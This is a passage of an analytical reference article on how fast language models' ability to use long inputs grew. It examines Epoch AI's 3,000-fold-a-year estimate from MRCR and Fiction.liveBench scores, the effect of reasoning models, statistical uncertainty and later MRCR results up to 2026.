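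*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tested how well ten models could judge claims about whole novels. The models did much better when a single sentence was enough to judge a claim than when they had to reason about the whole book. Fiction.liveBench combines its questions into one score for each length, so the score can't show which kind of question a model got wrong.

### What changes when a story gets shorter

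Shortening a story may make it easier or harder. A short version may be easier because it leaves out subplots, puts the key details close together, or states outright something the original only hinted at. It may be harder if the original repeats a clue several times and the short version gives it only once. The fall in accuracy from short to long versions therefore combines the effects of length and rewriting, and the published scores don't show how much each contributes.

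Adding unrelated text to a short story, as Dhara and Sheth did with their question-answering excerpts, would isolate the effect of length better. But it would be less realistic, because the extra chapters of a real novel involve the same characters and can mislead a reader about them. Huang and colleagues also found some material hard to shorten or lengthen. They began their code test at 32,000 tokens because they saw no meaningful way to compress a whole repository to 8,000 or 16,000, and they left some realistic tasks at their original lengths because changing the length would have distorted them.

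The scores are coarse because each of the 36 questions is worth 2.8 percentage points. A model with 28 correct answers scores 77.8% and one with 29 scores 80.6%, so a single answer can put a model above or below Epoch AI's cut-off.

The test may have fewer than 36 questions at some lengths. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports scores of 100% for o3 and 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at 128,000 tokens. No whole number of correct answers out of 36 gives 90.6%, but 29 out of 32 does. Some questions may therefore be left out at that length, although averaging several runs could also explain the figure (this reference's own inference). If there were 32 questions, o3 answered three more correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder also reported that o3's accuracy declined on longer inputs, where Gemini 2.5 Pro led.

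Accuracy on both tests also depends on how much a model reasons before it answers. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 twice each, and the label on the second entry appears to indicate a reasoning allowance of 8,000 tokens. With that allowance, their 80% lengths are 4.2 to 5.2 times as long, by this reference's calculation. Claude Sonnet 4's 80% length rises from about 2,600 tokens to 13,500, while its context window stays at 200,000 tokens.

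Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens. A few of the strongest models still scored above 80% at that length, so Epoch AI had to extrapolate to estimate where they would fall below that level.

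## How was ability found to be growing faster than the window?

Epoch AI converted each model's scores on MRCR and Fiction.liveBench into a single figure, the input length at which the model scores 80%. Among the best models, that length rose at a rate equivalent to 3,000-fold a year from September 2024 to June 2025, compared with 30-fold a year for context windows.

### From test scores to an 80% length

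Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length for each model and each test. A straight line on that scale means a model loses the same number of percentage points every time the input doubles. The lines matched the scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.79.

The 80% length is the length at which the line crosses 80% accuracy. If the line passes through accuracy *A* at length *L* and falls by *b* points each time the length doubles, the 80% length is *L* × 2^((*A* − 80)/*b*).

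If a hypothetical model's line passes through 95% at 1,000 tokens and 65% at 64,000, it drops 30 points over six doublings, or 5 points per doubling. Falling 15 points from 95% to 80% therefore takes three doublings, so the model's 80% length is 8,000 tokens.

A straight line gives impossible scores if extended far enough. The invented model's line reaches 100% at 500 tokens and 105% at 250. Epoch AI acknowledged this drawback but found the line a simple and effective way to estimate the 80% length.

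The next step was to remove models with an 80% length below 50 tokens, on the grounds that they couldn't do the task even with short inputs. The published table still lists two small Gemma 3 models at 30 and 38 tokens, but neither ranked high enough to affect the trend.

Epoch AI had Fiction.liveBench scores for 37 models and MRCR scores for 49. Thirty models had both, so 26 of the 56 models with any score had only one (this reference's own calculation).

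The two tests produce different ranges of 80% lengths, so a model with only one score could look better or worse because of which test was used. To avoid this, Epoch AI estimated the missing length from the available one, using a line fitted to the logarithms of the two lengths for models with both scores. The line's R² was 0.37, so a model's length on one test only roughly predicts its length on the other.

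Epoch AI then averaged the two lengths for each model. If the invented model had an 80% length of 8,000 tokens on one test and 24,000 on the other, its combined length would be 16,000. The calculation is the same whether the 24,000 comes from actual scores or from the fitted relationship.

Finally, Epoch AI applied the top-ten rule to the combined lengths and fitted a growth trend, as it had for context windows. The table marks 30 entries that met the rule, and some of these are different versions or settings of the same model.

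### The 3,000-fold estimate

The fitted line rises 3,000-fold a year, so the 80% length doubles about every 32 days. The 90% interval, from the same kind of bootstrap, is 200-fold to 20,000-fold a year, or a doubling every 48 days to every 26 days. The line's R² is 0.59, lower than the 0.76 for context windows. Refitting the line to the 30 entries gives about 2,900-fold a year and the same R². The doubling times and the refit are this reference's own calculations.

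Epoch AI's headline is that the 80% length of top models rose "by over 250x in the past 9 months". This is probably the estimate of 3,000-fold growth a year, expressed over a shorter period. The 30 entries span 254 days, from 24 September 2024 to 5 June 2025, and growth at that yearly rate would be about 260-fold over the span (3,000^(254/365)). The refitted line also rises roughly 260-fold, from about 275 tokens to about 71,000.

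The longest 80% length rose less than the fitted line did. It increased 128-fold, from 6,855 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 876,930 for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fitted line rises more because it starts far below the record. The first ten models with scores all met the top-ten rule automatically, so even Qwen Turbo, at 57 tokens, was included. These calculations and the inference are again this reference's own.

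### How much of the window models used well

Dividing a model's 80% length by its context window gives the share of the window the model could use to that standard. The lengths and windows below come from Epoch AI, and the shares were calculated for this reference.

| Model | Release | Window (tokens) | 80% length (tokens) | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 | 0.3% |
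| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 200,000 | 3,685 | 1.8% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,614 | 9.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 | 88% |

Llama 4 Scout's 464 tokens are about 350 words, or roughly a page of a book. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart and promoted GPT-4.1 for its million-token window and improved long-context comprehension. o3's window was a fifth as large, but its 80% length was 52 times that of GPT-4.1.

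The 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro holds only for these two tests. On the 8-needle version of Google's MRCR-V2, the model scored 16.4% on inputs of exactly 1 million tokens, according to *Gemini 2.5*. The estimate of the input length at which its score falls to 80% also depends on extrapolation, because it still scored above 90% on Fiction.liveBench's longest inputs, according to The Decoder.

Ability can't grow faster than the window indefinitely, because a model can't use text that it can't accept. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80% length could grow by only 14% before it reached the window's limit. At a growth rate of 3,000-fold a year, that would take six days (this reference's own calculation). The fast growth up to mid-2025 was possible because models had started out using so little of their windows.

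### Did reasoning cause the jump?

The most obvious explanation is reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Google trains its models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. *Gemini 2.5* describes models that can spend tens of thousands of steps thinking first. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, twelve days before the first release in the 80%-length data.

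Reasoning models hold most of the top places in Epoch AI's table. All four entries above 100,000 tokens are reasoning models, as are at least 12 of the 15 above 10,000. The other three are Grok-3 and two entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash with no stated reasoning allowance.

Models that answered without reasoning first improved much less. GPT-4.5, a large model of this kind, came out in February 2025 with an 80% length of 6,746 tokens, slightly below Gemini 1.5 Pro's from five months earlier. Grok-3, which Epoch AI apparently tested without its extended-thinking mode, reached 14,693 tokens in April 2025, about twice Gemini 1.5 Pro's length. The overall record had risen about 18-fold by then.

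Comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning are better evidence, since nothing else about the model changes. With a reasoning allowance of 8,000 tokens, the three Claude models' 80% lengths rose four- to fivefold. That of the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose nearly eightfold, from 18,442 tokens to 141,892. The Flash comparison is less certain because that model adjusts the length of its reasoning automatically unless the user sets a limit, so it may have reasoned in both cases.

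Bai, Tu and colleagues' *LongBench v2* (2024) provides a similar comparison on a different test. It has 503 multiple-choice questions about documents of 8,000 to 2 million words, including reports, code and long conversations. The public leaderboard shows three Qwen3 models with thinking turned off and with up to 16,000 tokens of thinking:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain, up to 32,000 words | Gain, 32,000 to 128,000 words | Gain, over 128,000 words |
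|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 40.4% | 50.1% | 12.7 points | 7.4 points | 9.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.8% | 49.2% | 19.4 points | 3.0 points | 10.2 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.6% | 42.5% | 17.0 points | 3.9 points | 10.2 points |

Each model gained about 10 points overall, but the largest gains came on the shortest documents. Thinking seems to have made the models better at answering hard questions in general, rather than at handling long inputs specifically. The comparison between lengths is rough, though, because each length group has a different mix of tasks.

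A general improvement of this kind can still raise the 80% length considerably. If the invented model scored 10 points higher at every length, it would still lose 5 points per doubling, but its 80% length would rise by two doublings, from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. That fourfold increase is close to what the Claude models gained from reasoning, so those gains could have come without any improvement in how the models cope with length.

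### Where reasoning doesn't help

On tasks that mainly require finding text, reasoning has little effect or makes scores slightly worse. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) tests the same models with and without thinking on RULER, the set of synthetic long-input tasks. Thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's average score from 93.7% to 91.0%, although it had raised the model's LongBench v2 score by 10 points. The developers suggest that retrieval doesn't depend on reasoning, and that the extra text from thinking may interfere with retrieval.

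Comparisons between different models also show that reasoning doesn't guarantee good retrieval. *LoongRL* (2025), a paper on training models to reason over long inputs, reports RULER scores for GPT-4o, which answers directly, and for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. At 4,000 tokens, the three scored within two points of each other. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 89.1%, DeepSeek-R1 85.1% and o3-mini 65.4%.

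OpenAI's results on MRCR, which requires both retrieval and some counting, are mixed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), o3 with high reasoning effort scored 55.0% on the 2-needle test with inputs of roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, scored 57.2%. But The Decoder reported that o3 scored 100% on Fiction.liveBench at 128,000 tokens, so o3's combined 80% length of about 126,000 tokens probably mostly reflects how well it understands stories.

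GPT-5 scored 95.2% on the same MRCR setting in August 2025, 40 points higher than o3. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning alone can't account for the difference. OpenAI also found that raising GPT-5's reasoning effort above low added little on relatively simple long-context retrieval.

Reasoning can help more when a question draws on several parts of a document, but how much it helps still depends on the model. Artificial Analysis (2025) tested models on questions such as comparing financial figures across company reports. The reasoning model o3 came first with 69.3%, but GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored higher than the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini.

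*Oolong* (2025), a test of combining information from across a long input, found that Olmo reasoning models did far better than their counterparts that answer directly. The reasoning version of the small Qwen3-4B scored almost zero because it usually reached its output limit, up to 256,000 tokens, without answering. Even for models that do finish, longer thinking stops helping at some point. In *LEAPS* (2026), which tests pattern learning and tracking changes, scores sometimes rose when the thinking allowance went from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but then levelled off.

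### Other causes

Reasoning explains only part of the 128-fold rise from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it lengthened the 80% length four- to eightfold, as in the comparisons of the same model, other improvements would have to account for the remaining 16- to 32-fold increase (this reference's own calculation). This split is rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro may have used more than 8,000 tokens of reasoning, and training a model to reason may also improve its direct answers.

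Google also worked on long inputs directly. *Gemini 2.5* credits advances in model design and data, and describes harder internal tests that helped steer the research. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, scores on 8-needle MRCR-V2 rose from 26.2% to 58.0% for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but only from 12.1% to 16.4% at 1 million. On LOFT, a set of difficult retrieval tasks, the score at 1 million tokens rose from 47.1% to 69.8%. These figures reflect all the changes combined, including reasoning.

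Jack Rae, a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind, described both kinds of work in *Scaling "Thinking"*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental. He said his colleagues had worked hard to make the long window effective as well as long. He also said long context and reasoning were "stacking really well", because some problems require a model to read a lot of text and think about it at length. That would mean the two causes partly multiply each other's effect, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributed.

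The timing only weakly supports the reasoning explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of general capability grew almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two before. Epoch AI notes that this change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but estimates that it happened in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The 80%-length data begin after o1-preview, so they can't show whether growth in long-context ability sped up when reasoning models arrived.

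The jump is also large partly because ordinary gains in accuracy can greatly increase the 80% length. Suppose the invented model still scored 95% at 1,000 tokens but lost only 1.5 points, instead of 5, each time the input doubled. Its accuracy at 64,000 tokens would rise from 65% to 86%, a large but unremarkable improvement. Its 80% length would rise 128-fold, from 8,000 tokens to 1,024,000, which matches the increase from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several ordinary improvements in accuracy could together have produced the whole rise.

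### How confident Epoch AI was

The 90% intervals for the two growth estimates don't overlap. The interval for context windows ends at 50-fold a year, and the one for 80% lengths begins at 200-fold. The estimates cover different periods, since the window data start in May 2023, but ability also grew faster over the months they share. From September 2024 to June 2025, the longest window grew fivefold, while the longest 80% length grew 128-fold (this reference's own calculation).

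Epoch AI wrote in its summary that models' ability to use their input was "improving even faster" than windows were growing. It was more cautious in its notes on the method, because the test data covered less than a year and only a few models had 80% lengths of 100,000 tokens or more. There it concluded that long-context abilities were "probably growing faster than overall context window length", at a rate that was "difficult to characterize precisely".

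## How uncertain is the growth rate?

Epoch AI's figure of 3,000-fold a year could be roughly ten times too high or too low. It is much more certain that ability grew faster than the context window between September 2024 and June 2025, because the difference in growth was so large. The recalculations below are this report's own and use Epoch AI's published table.

### Why nine months of data give a wide interval

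The growth rate is the slope of a straight line through 30 points, with release date on one axis and the logarithm of the 80% length on the other. The points don't lie exactly on the line, so a different set of models would have produced a somewhat different slope. The standard error measures how large that difference would typically be. For a slope it is roughly

*s* / (*d* × √*n*)

where *s* is the typical distance of the points from the line, *d* is the standard deviation of the release dates, and *n* is the number of points.

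In Epoch AI's data, *s* is 0.64 in base-10 logarithms, so a typical model's 80% length differs from the line's prediction by a factor of about 4.4. The release dates have a standard deviation of 78 days, or 0.21 years, and the square root of 30 is about 5.5. Dividing 0.64 by the product of 0.21 and 5.5 gives a standard error of about 0.55.

The slope is 3.47, which corresponds to 2,900-fold growth a year (10^3.47). A 90% interval extends 1.7 standard errors on either side, from 2.53 to 4.40. That is 340-fold to 25,000-fold growth a year, close to the 200-fold to 20,000-fold that Epoch AI found with its bootstrap. The range is wide because an error of 1 in the slope changes the annual rate by a factor of ten.

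The growth rate is uncertain mainly because the data cover only 0.7 years. If the same number of models with the same scatter had been spread over two years, *d* would have been 2.9 times as large and the standard error would have been divided by 2.9. The top of Epoch AI's interval would then have been about 5 times the bottom (100^(1/2.9)) instead of 100 times. Getting the same precision from 0.7 years of data would have taken about 250 models instead of 30, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of models.

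Quoting the growth per year also makes the interval look wider, because the data cover only 254 days and the growth has to be projected onto a full year. Over those 254 days, the same interval runs from 40-fold to 980-fold, so the top is about 25 times the bottom.

A similar measure of AI progress has a record more than eight times as long as Epoch AI's nine months. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Even with this longer record, they thought growth might have sped up since 2024. With only nine months of data, it is hard to tell steady growth from a few sudden jumps.

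The record 80% length did in fact rise in jumps, so its growth rate depends heavily on when the series ends. Each row of this table starts from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 6,855 tokens on 24 September 2024:

| End of series | Record holder | 80% length (tokens) | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 19,614 | 2.9-fold | 96-fold |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 122,505 | 18-fold | 320-fold |
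| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 125,941 | 18-fold | 180-fold |
| 20 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (8,000-token reasoning allowance) | 141,892 | 21-fold | 104-fold |
| 5 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 876,930 | 128-fold | 1,070-fold |

For the last row, the increase is 876,930 / 6,855, or 128-fold, over 254 days (0.696 years), so the annual rate is 128^(1/0.696), or about 1,070-fold. Without that one model the rate would be 104-fold, so a single release raised the estimate about tenfold in 16 days.

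### What the bootstrap leaves out

A line fitted to all 30 entries depends less on the last entry than the record does. Epoch AI's bootstrap tests this dependence by leaving some entries out of each random draw. If each draw has 30 entries, any particular entry is missing from about 36% of draws ((29/30)^30), so the interval reflects how the estimated growth rate changes without the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

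The bootstrap is a weaker test of whether the growth rate depends on a group of entries, because it rarely leaves out the whole group. Four early models with 80% lengths of 307 tokens or less pull the start of the line down, and only about 1.4% of draws ((26/30)^30) omit all four.

It also treats the entries as independent, although many are closely related. Twelve of the 30 are Google models. Of the 11 released on or after 25 March 2025, seven are versions or settings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The upper end of the line therefore depends largely on one family of models, and the data contain less information than 30 unrelated models would.

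Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow even when the data are independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated small tests where each model's true accuracy was known. Intervals from the bootstrap and from the usual formula both contained the true value less often than they should have. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The formula also failed on small tests with related groups of questions, even with the standard correction for grouping. These simulations concerned accuracy on a test rather than growth over time, but Epoch AI's 30 entries are also few and related.

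Random errors in individual 80% lengths add to the scatter around the line, so the bootstrap interval already reflects them. It doesn't account for errors that affect many models in the same way, or for the effect of choices such as which test to use, which models to include and where to set the cut-off.

### How the top-ten rule steepens the line

The first ten models with scores met the top-ten rule automatically, so the early part of the series includes very weak models, such as Qwen Turbo at 57 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 76. By June 2025, a model needed a score above 14,000 tokens to qualify.

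The rule therefore removed weak models only from the later part of the series. It excluded 19 entries with 80% lengths of at least 50 tokens, all dated 25 February 2025 or later. The line would have sloped upwards even if models had not improved, because it starts with a mixture of weak and strong models and ends with only strong ones.

This table shows how the rate changes with the choice of entries. The intervals come from the standard-error formula rather than a bootstrap.

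| Entries used | Number | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that met the top-ten rule | 30 | 2,900-fold | 340 to 25,000 |
| Without the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 1,450-fold | 170 to 12,500 |
| Without the two below 100 tokens | 28 | 1,070-fold | 110 to 10,000 |
| Without the four at 307 tokens or less | 26 | 410-fold | 34 to 4,900 |
| Without the first ten | 20 | 200,000-fold | 3,500 to 12 million |
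| Every entry of at least 50 tokens, with no top-ten rule | 49 | 57-fold | 5 to 650 |

Dropping the four weakest early models cuts the growth rate to a seventh of its original value. Two of them qualified only because Epoch AI set its minimum at 50 tokens. A minimum of 100 would have cut the rate by almost two thirds, and it would have been just as reasonable, since a model that fails beyond 100 tokens can't do these tasks at any useful length.

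Dropping all ten early models has the opposite effect, because this also removes strong ones such as o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The remaining entries cover only four and a half months, from a weak start in January to the record in June. The resulting rate of 200,000-fold is too uncertain to be useful.

The 57-fold rate in the last row measures something different from the main estimate, because it includes small, cheap models that nobody expected to lead. More of these models appear later in the series, which lowers the rate. The comparison is still useful because the two estimates differ only in the top-ten rule, and the rate is lower by a factor of about 50 without it.

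The weakest models have this influence because the scale is logarithmic. The difference between 57 and 900 tokens counts as much as that between 57,000 and 900,000, although only the second matters to someone with a long document. The lowest figures are also doubtful. A 2-needle MRCR conversation must contain at least two complete pieces of writing, which don't fit into 57 tokens, or about 43 words. Such figures probably come from extending a fitted line below the shortest inputs tested.

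### The same model with different 80% lengths

The table lists two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro that appear to be the same model. The experimental version of 25 March 2025 has an 80% length of 122,505 tokens, about nine times the 13,643 tokens listed for the preview version of 9 April. Willison, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview pricing*, describes the preview as a paid option for a model that remained free under its earlier name. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* also describes the change as moving the model into public preview, with higher rate limits.

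The gap could be partly due to different amounts of reasoning, random variation between runs, or scores on only one of the two tests. The published table doesn't include the separate test results needed to settle this. The ninefold difference between two measurements of one model is larger than the roughly sixfold jump that set the June record. If the June version's 80% length were a ninth of the published figure, it would be about 98,000 tokens, and the model would not have set a record.

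Giving both entries the same length changes the fitted trend less. The rate is about 2,350-fold a year if both use the lower figure and about 3,900-fold if both use the higher one.

The reasoning allowance makes a similar difference. The trend includes two entries for the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which differ almost eightfold, and there is no single correct setting. Only one of the first ten entries, o1, is a reasoning model, but most of the other 20 are, so part of the measured growth comes from letting models do more work per question. That is a real improvement for users, although it costs more and takes longer.

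### How small gains become large ones

How far a gain in accuracy stretches the 80% length depends on how steeply the model's accuracy declines. If a model loses *b* percentage points each time the input doubles, and its accuracy then improves by *g* points at every length, its 80% length is multiplied by 2^(*g*/*b*). The effect is greatest for models whose accuracy declines slowly:

| Accuracy lost per doubling | 2.8 points more (one question in 36) | 6.7 points more | 10 points more |
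|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |
| 2 points | 2.6-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 point | 6.9-fold | 102-fold | 1,024-fold |

The same ten-point improvement in score makes the 80% length 4 times as long for a model whose score falls steeply as inputs get longer, and about 1,000 times as long for one whose score falls gently. Errors in the score are magnified in the same way. As models get better at long inputs, their curves flatten, so the longest 80% lengths in the series are likely to be the least reliable.

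The choice of 80% matters for the same reason. Take as the older model the invented one that scores 95% at 1,000 tokens and loses 5 points per doubling, and as the newer model its improved version, which loses only 1.5. The growth from one to the other depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Older model (tokens) | Newer model (tokens) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5-fold |
| 80% | 8,000 | 1,024,000 | 128-fold |
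| 70% | 32,000 | 104 million | 3,300-fold |

Every row uses the same models and scores. The last row shows that the calculation can produce a length far beyond the context window of any model on sale.

By contrast, the choice of cut-off hardly affected the growth rate in METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) compares METR's results at two cut-offs. The tasks that models completed 80% of the time were about a quarter as long as those they completed half the time, but the two lengths doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 and 212 days respectively.

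The growth rate changes little with the cut-off when models' curves have similar slopes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, uses a baseline method that gives every model the same slope, so a different cut-off multiplies every model's length by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Epoch AI fitted a separate slope for each model, so its growth rate can change with the cut-off. It published only the 80% lengths, so the size of that change is unknown.

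### Errors in the scores

Fiction.liveBench has only 36 questions, so chance has a large effect on its scores. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 6.7 percentage points for 80% accuracy on 36 questions. An error of that size, in the same direction at every input length, would make a model's 80% length wrong by a factor of 2.5 if its accuracy falls 5 points with each doubling of input length, and by a factor of about 100 if it falls 1 point.

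Bowyer and colleagues recommend using the Wilson interval instead for small tests. If a model answers 29 of 36 questions correctly, or 80.6%, its 95% Wilson interval runs from 65% to 90%. The method also works for perfect scores, where the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The Decoder reported that o3 scored 100% at 128,000 tokens. If that score came from 36 questions, o3's true accuracy could be as low as about 90%.

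Testing at several lengths removes less of this error than it might seem to, because every length uses versions of the same 30 stories. If those stories happen to suit a model, its scores are likely to be too high at every length, which raises the whole line. But all the models answer the same questions, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard set partly cancels out in comparisons between them.

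The 6.7-point figure doesn't apply to MRCR, which gives partial credit. Partial scores tend to vary less than all-or-nothing ones. For the same number of items, the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error.

#### Extrapolation beyond the longest stories

The record of 876,930 tokens comes from extending a line far beyond Fiction.liveBench's longest inputs, which are 192,000 tokens. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored above 90% at that length. Epoch AI acknowledged that such estimates are less reliable.

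The result depends heavily on the slope. A line that passes through 90% at 192,000 tokens reaches 80% at 768,000 tokens if it falls 5 points per doubling of length, at 1.9 million if it falls 3, and at 6.1 million if it falls 2. With 36 questions per length, a difference of a point or two in the slope could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy may also stop following a straight line as inputs get longer. According to The Decoder, o3 performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 128,000 tokens, but its performance dropped sharply at 192,000. A line fitted only to its results on shorter inputs would have missed that drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have had a similar drop at 300,000 tokens that Fiction.liveBench would not have shown.

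#### Missing scores

Epoch AI's estimates of the missing lengths are imprecise for the 26 models with results from only one test. The R² is 0.37, which leaves about 79% of the original scatter (√(1 − 0.37)). If lengths on the missing test typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about six.

Estimated lengths also lie closer to the average than real ones would. This makes the best models look worse on the missing test and the worst ones look better, which could lower the measured growth rate. The published table doesn't identify the models with estimated lengths, so readers can't refit the trend without them.

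#### The choice of the 2-needle test

The models' scores were more spread out on the 2-needle version of MRCR than on the harder versions, and a test that separates models is more informative than one that nearly all of them fail. But if newer models tend to do better, a wider spread can also make measured growth faster.

The harder versions would certainly have given shorter lengths for earlier and later models alike, so growth would not necessarily have been slower. Many earlier models might have scored below 80% at every tested length, leaving too few usable measurements to estimate a trend.

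#### How the two lengths are averaged

Epoch AI says that it averages the 80% lengths from the two tests but doesn't specify which kind of average it uses. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of 10,000 and 1 million tokens is 505,000, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 100,000. With growth this fast, the geometric mean would be the more natural choice, because a tenfold gain on either test raises it by the same factor.

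The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the longer of the two lengths. For example, a combined length of 876,930 tokens could come from about 1.7 million on one test and 50,000 on the other. The geometric mean of those lengths would be about 290,000. If newer models' results on the two tests differ more than older models' did, the arithmetic mean makes growth look faster than the geometric mean would. If each model's results on the two tests are similar, the choice of mean makes little difference.

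### Did ability really grow faster than the window?

The 3,000-fold and 30-fold rates cover different periods. The data on context windows include the rapid growth from a few thousand tokens to hundreds of thousands. The data on ability begin later, when the longest window was already 2 million tokens.

Over the months that both series cover, the gap is about as large as the two headline rates suggest. The longest window grew fivefold, or about 10-fold a year, while the record 80% length grew 128-fold, or about 1,070-fold a year. If the series had ended on 20 May, before the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the longest window would still have grown fivefold, but the record 80% length would have grown only 21-fold.

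Both records depend on very few models. Llama 4 Scout accounts for all of the growth in the longest window. Only four entries have 80% lengths above 100,000 tokens, and they come from three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3. Without those four entries, the record 80% length would have risen only 3.8-fold, to 25,747 tokens, less than the longest window grew.

A more robust comparison uses the three best results from each half of the period, split at 29 January 2025. It selects models the same way in both halves, so it avoids the uneven start that the top-ten rule created. The geometric mean of the three longest 80% lengths rose 29-fold, from about 8,700 tokens to about 250,000, while the geometric mean of the three longest windows rose 1.7-fold, from 1.6 million to 2.7 million. Without the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 80% length still rises 15-fold.

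It is also possible to compare the windows and 80% lengths of exactly the same models:

| Entries | Growth in 80% length per year (90% interval) | Growth in window per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 that met the top-ten rule for 80% length | 2,900-fold (340 to 25,000) | 2.2-fold (0.5 to 10) |
| All 49 of at least 50 tokens | 57-fold (5 to 650) | no growth (0.3 to 3.6) |

The intervals don't overlap in either row. The second row is more convincing because no selection rule favours later models and the best results have less influence. These intervals are probably too narrow, since related models count separately, but they could be considerably wider and still not overlap.

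A much harsher test removes both the four weakest early models and the four entries above 100,000 tokens. Among the remaining 22 entries, growth is about 30-fold a year, with an interval of 4-fold to 240-fold. The low end of that interval overlaps with plausible growth rates for context windows. But this test discards the best results of the period, which are the main evidence of progress, so it is weak evidence against Epoch AI's conclusion.

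"Faster" here means growth by a larger factor. In absolute terms, the longest window grew more over the period, by 8 million tokens compared with about 870,000 for the record 80% length. Comparing factors makes sense when the question is how quickly models were closing the gap between the input length they could accept and the length they could use. It also favours the quantity that started lower, since going from 7,000 tokens to 70,000 is the same tenfold gain as going from 1 million to 10 million.

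There is therefore good evidence that, on these two tests and in these nine months, models' ability to use long inputs grew faster than their context windows. Most reasonable ways of choosing and comparing the models support this conclusion, but the estimated growth rate ranges from tens to thousands of times a year depending on which of them is used.

The fitted line stood at about 71,000 tokens in June 2025. Extending it by a year gives 14 million tokens at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval and 1.4 billion at the top. Both exceed the longest window then on sale, so at either rate, growth in ability had to slow within the year unless windows also grew.

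## Has ability kept growing since mid-2025?

Ability has kept growing on the 8-needle version of MRCR, the only test with enough later scores to check. In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading model on Epoch AI's measure, scored above 80% only at the 8,000-token setting. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. This implies that the input length models can handle at above 80% grew at least 28-fold to 49-fold a year. The true rate could be higher, because GPT-6 Astra can't accept inputs much longer than these.

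As of early December 2026, Epoch AI's published data still ended in June 2025, and its estimate was still 3,000-fold a year. Its measure had little room left to grow, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80% length was already 88% of its window. With eight needles, the same model stayed above 80% over less than 2% of its window, which left later models plenty of room to improve. The series below therefore uses this harder test and leaves out Fiction.liveBench, so it is not a continuation of Epoch AI's series.

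The 80% lengths, fitted lines and growth rates in this section are this reference's own calculations from published scores.

### OpenAI's scores from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published 8-needle scores on its MRCR v2 for five successive models. The first two columns below come from its GPT-5.4 announcement, the third from *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and the last two from its GPT-6 Astra announcement.

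| Input length (tokens) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K–8K | 98.2% | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
| 8K–16K | 89.3% | 91.4% | 93.0% | – | – |
| 16K–32K | 95.3% | 97.2% | 96.5% | – | – |
| 32K–64K | 92.0% | 90.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| 64K–128K | 85.6% | 86.0% | 83.1% | – | – |
| 128K–256K | 77.0% | 79.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
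| 256K–512K | – | 57.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
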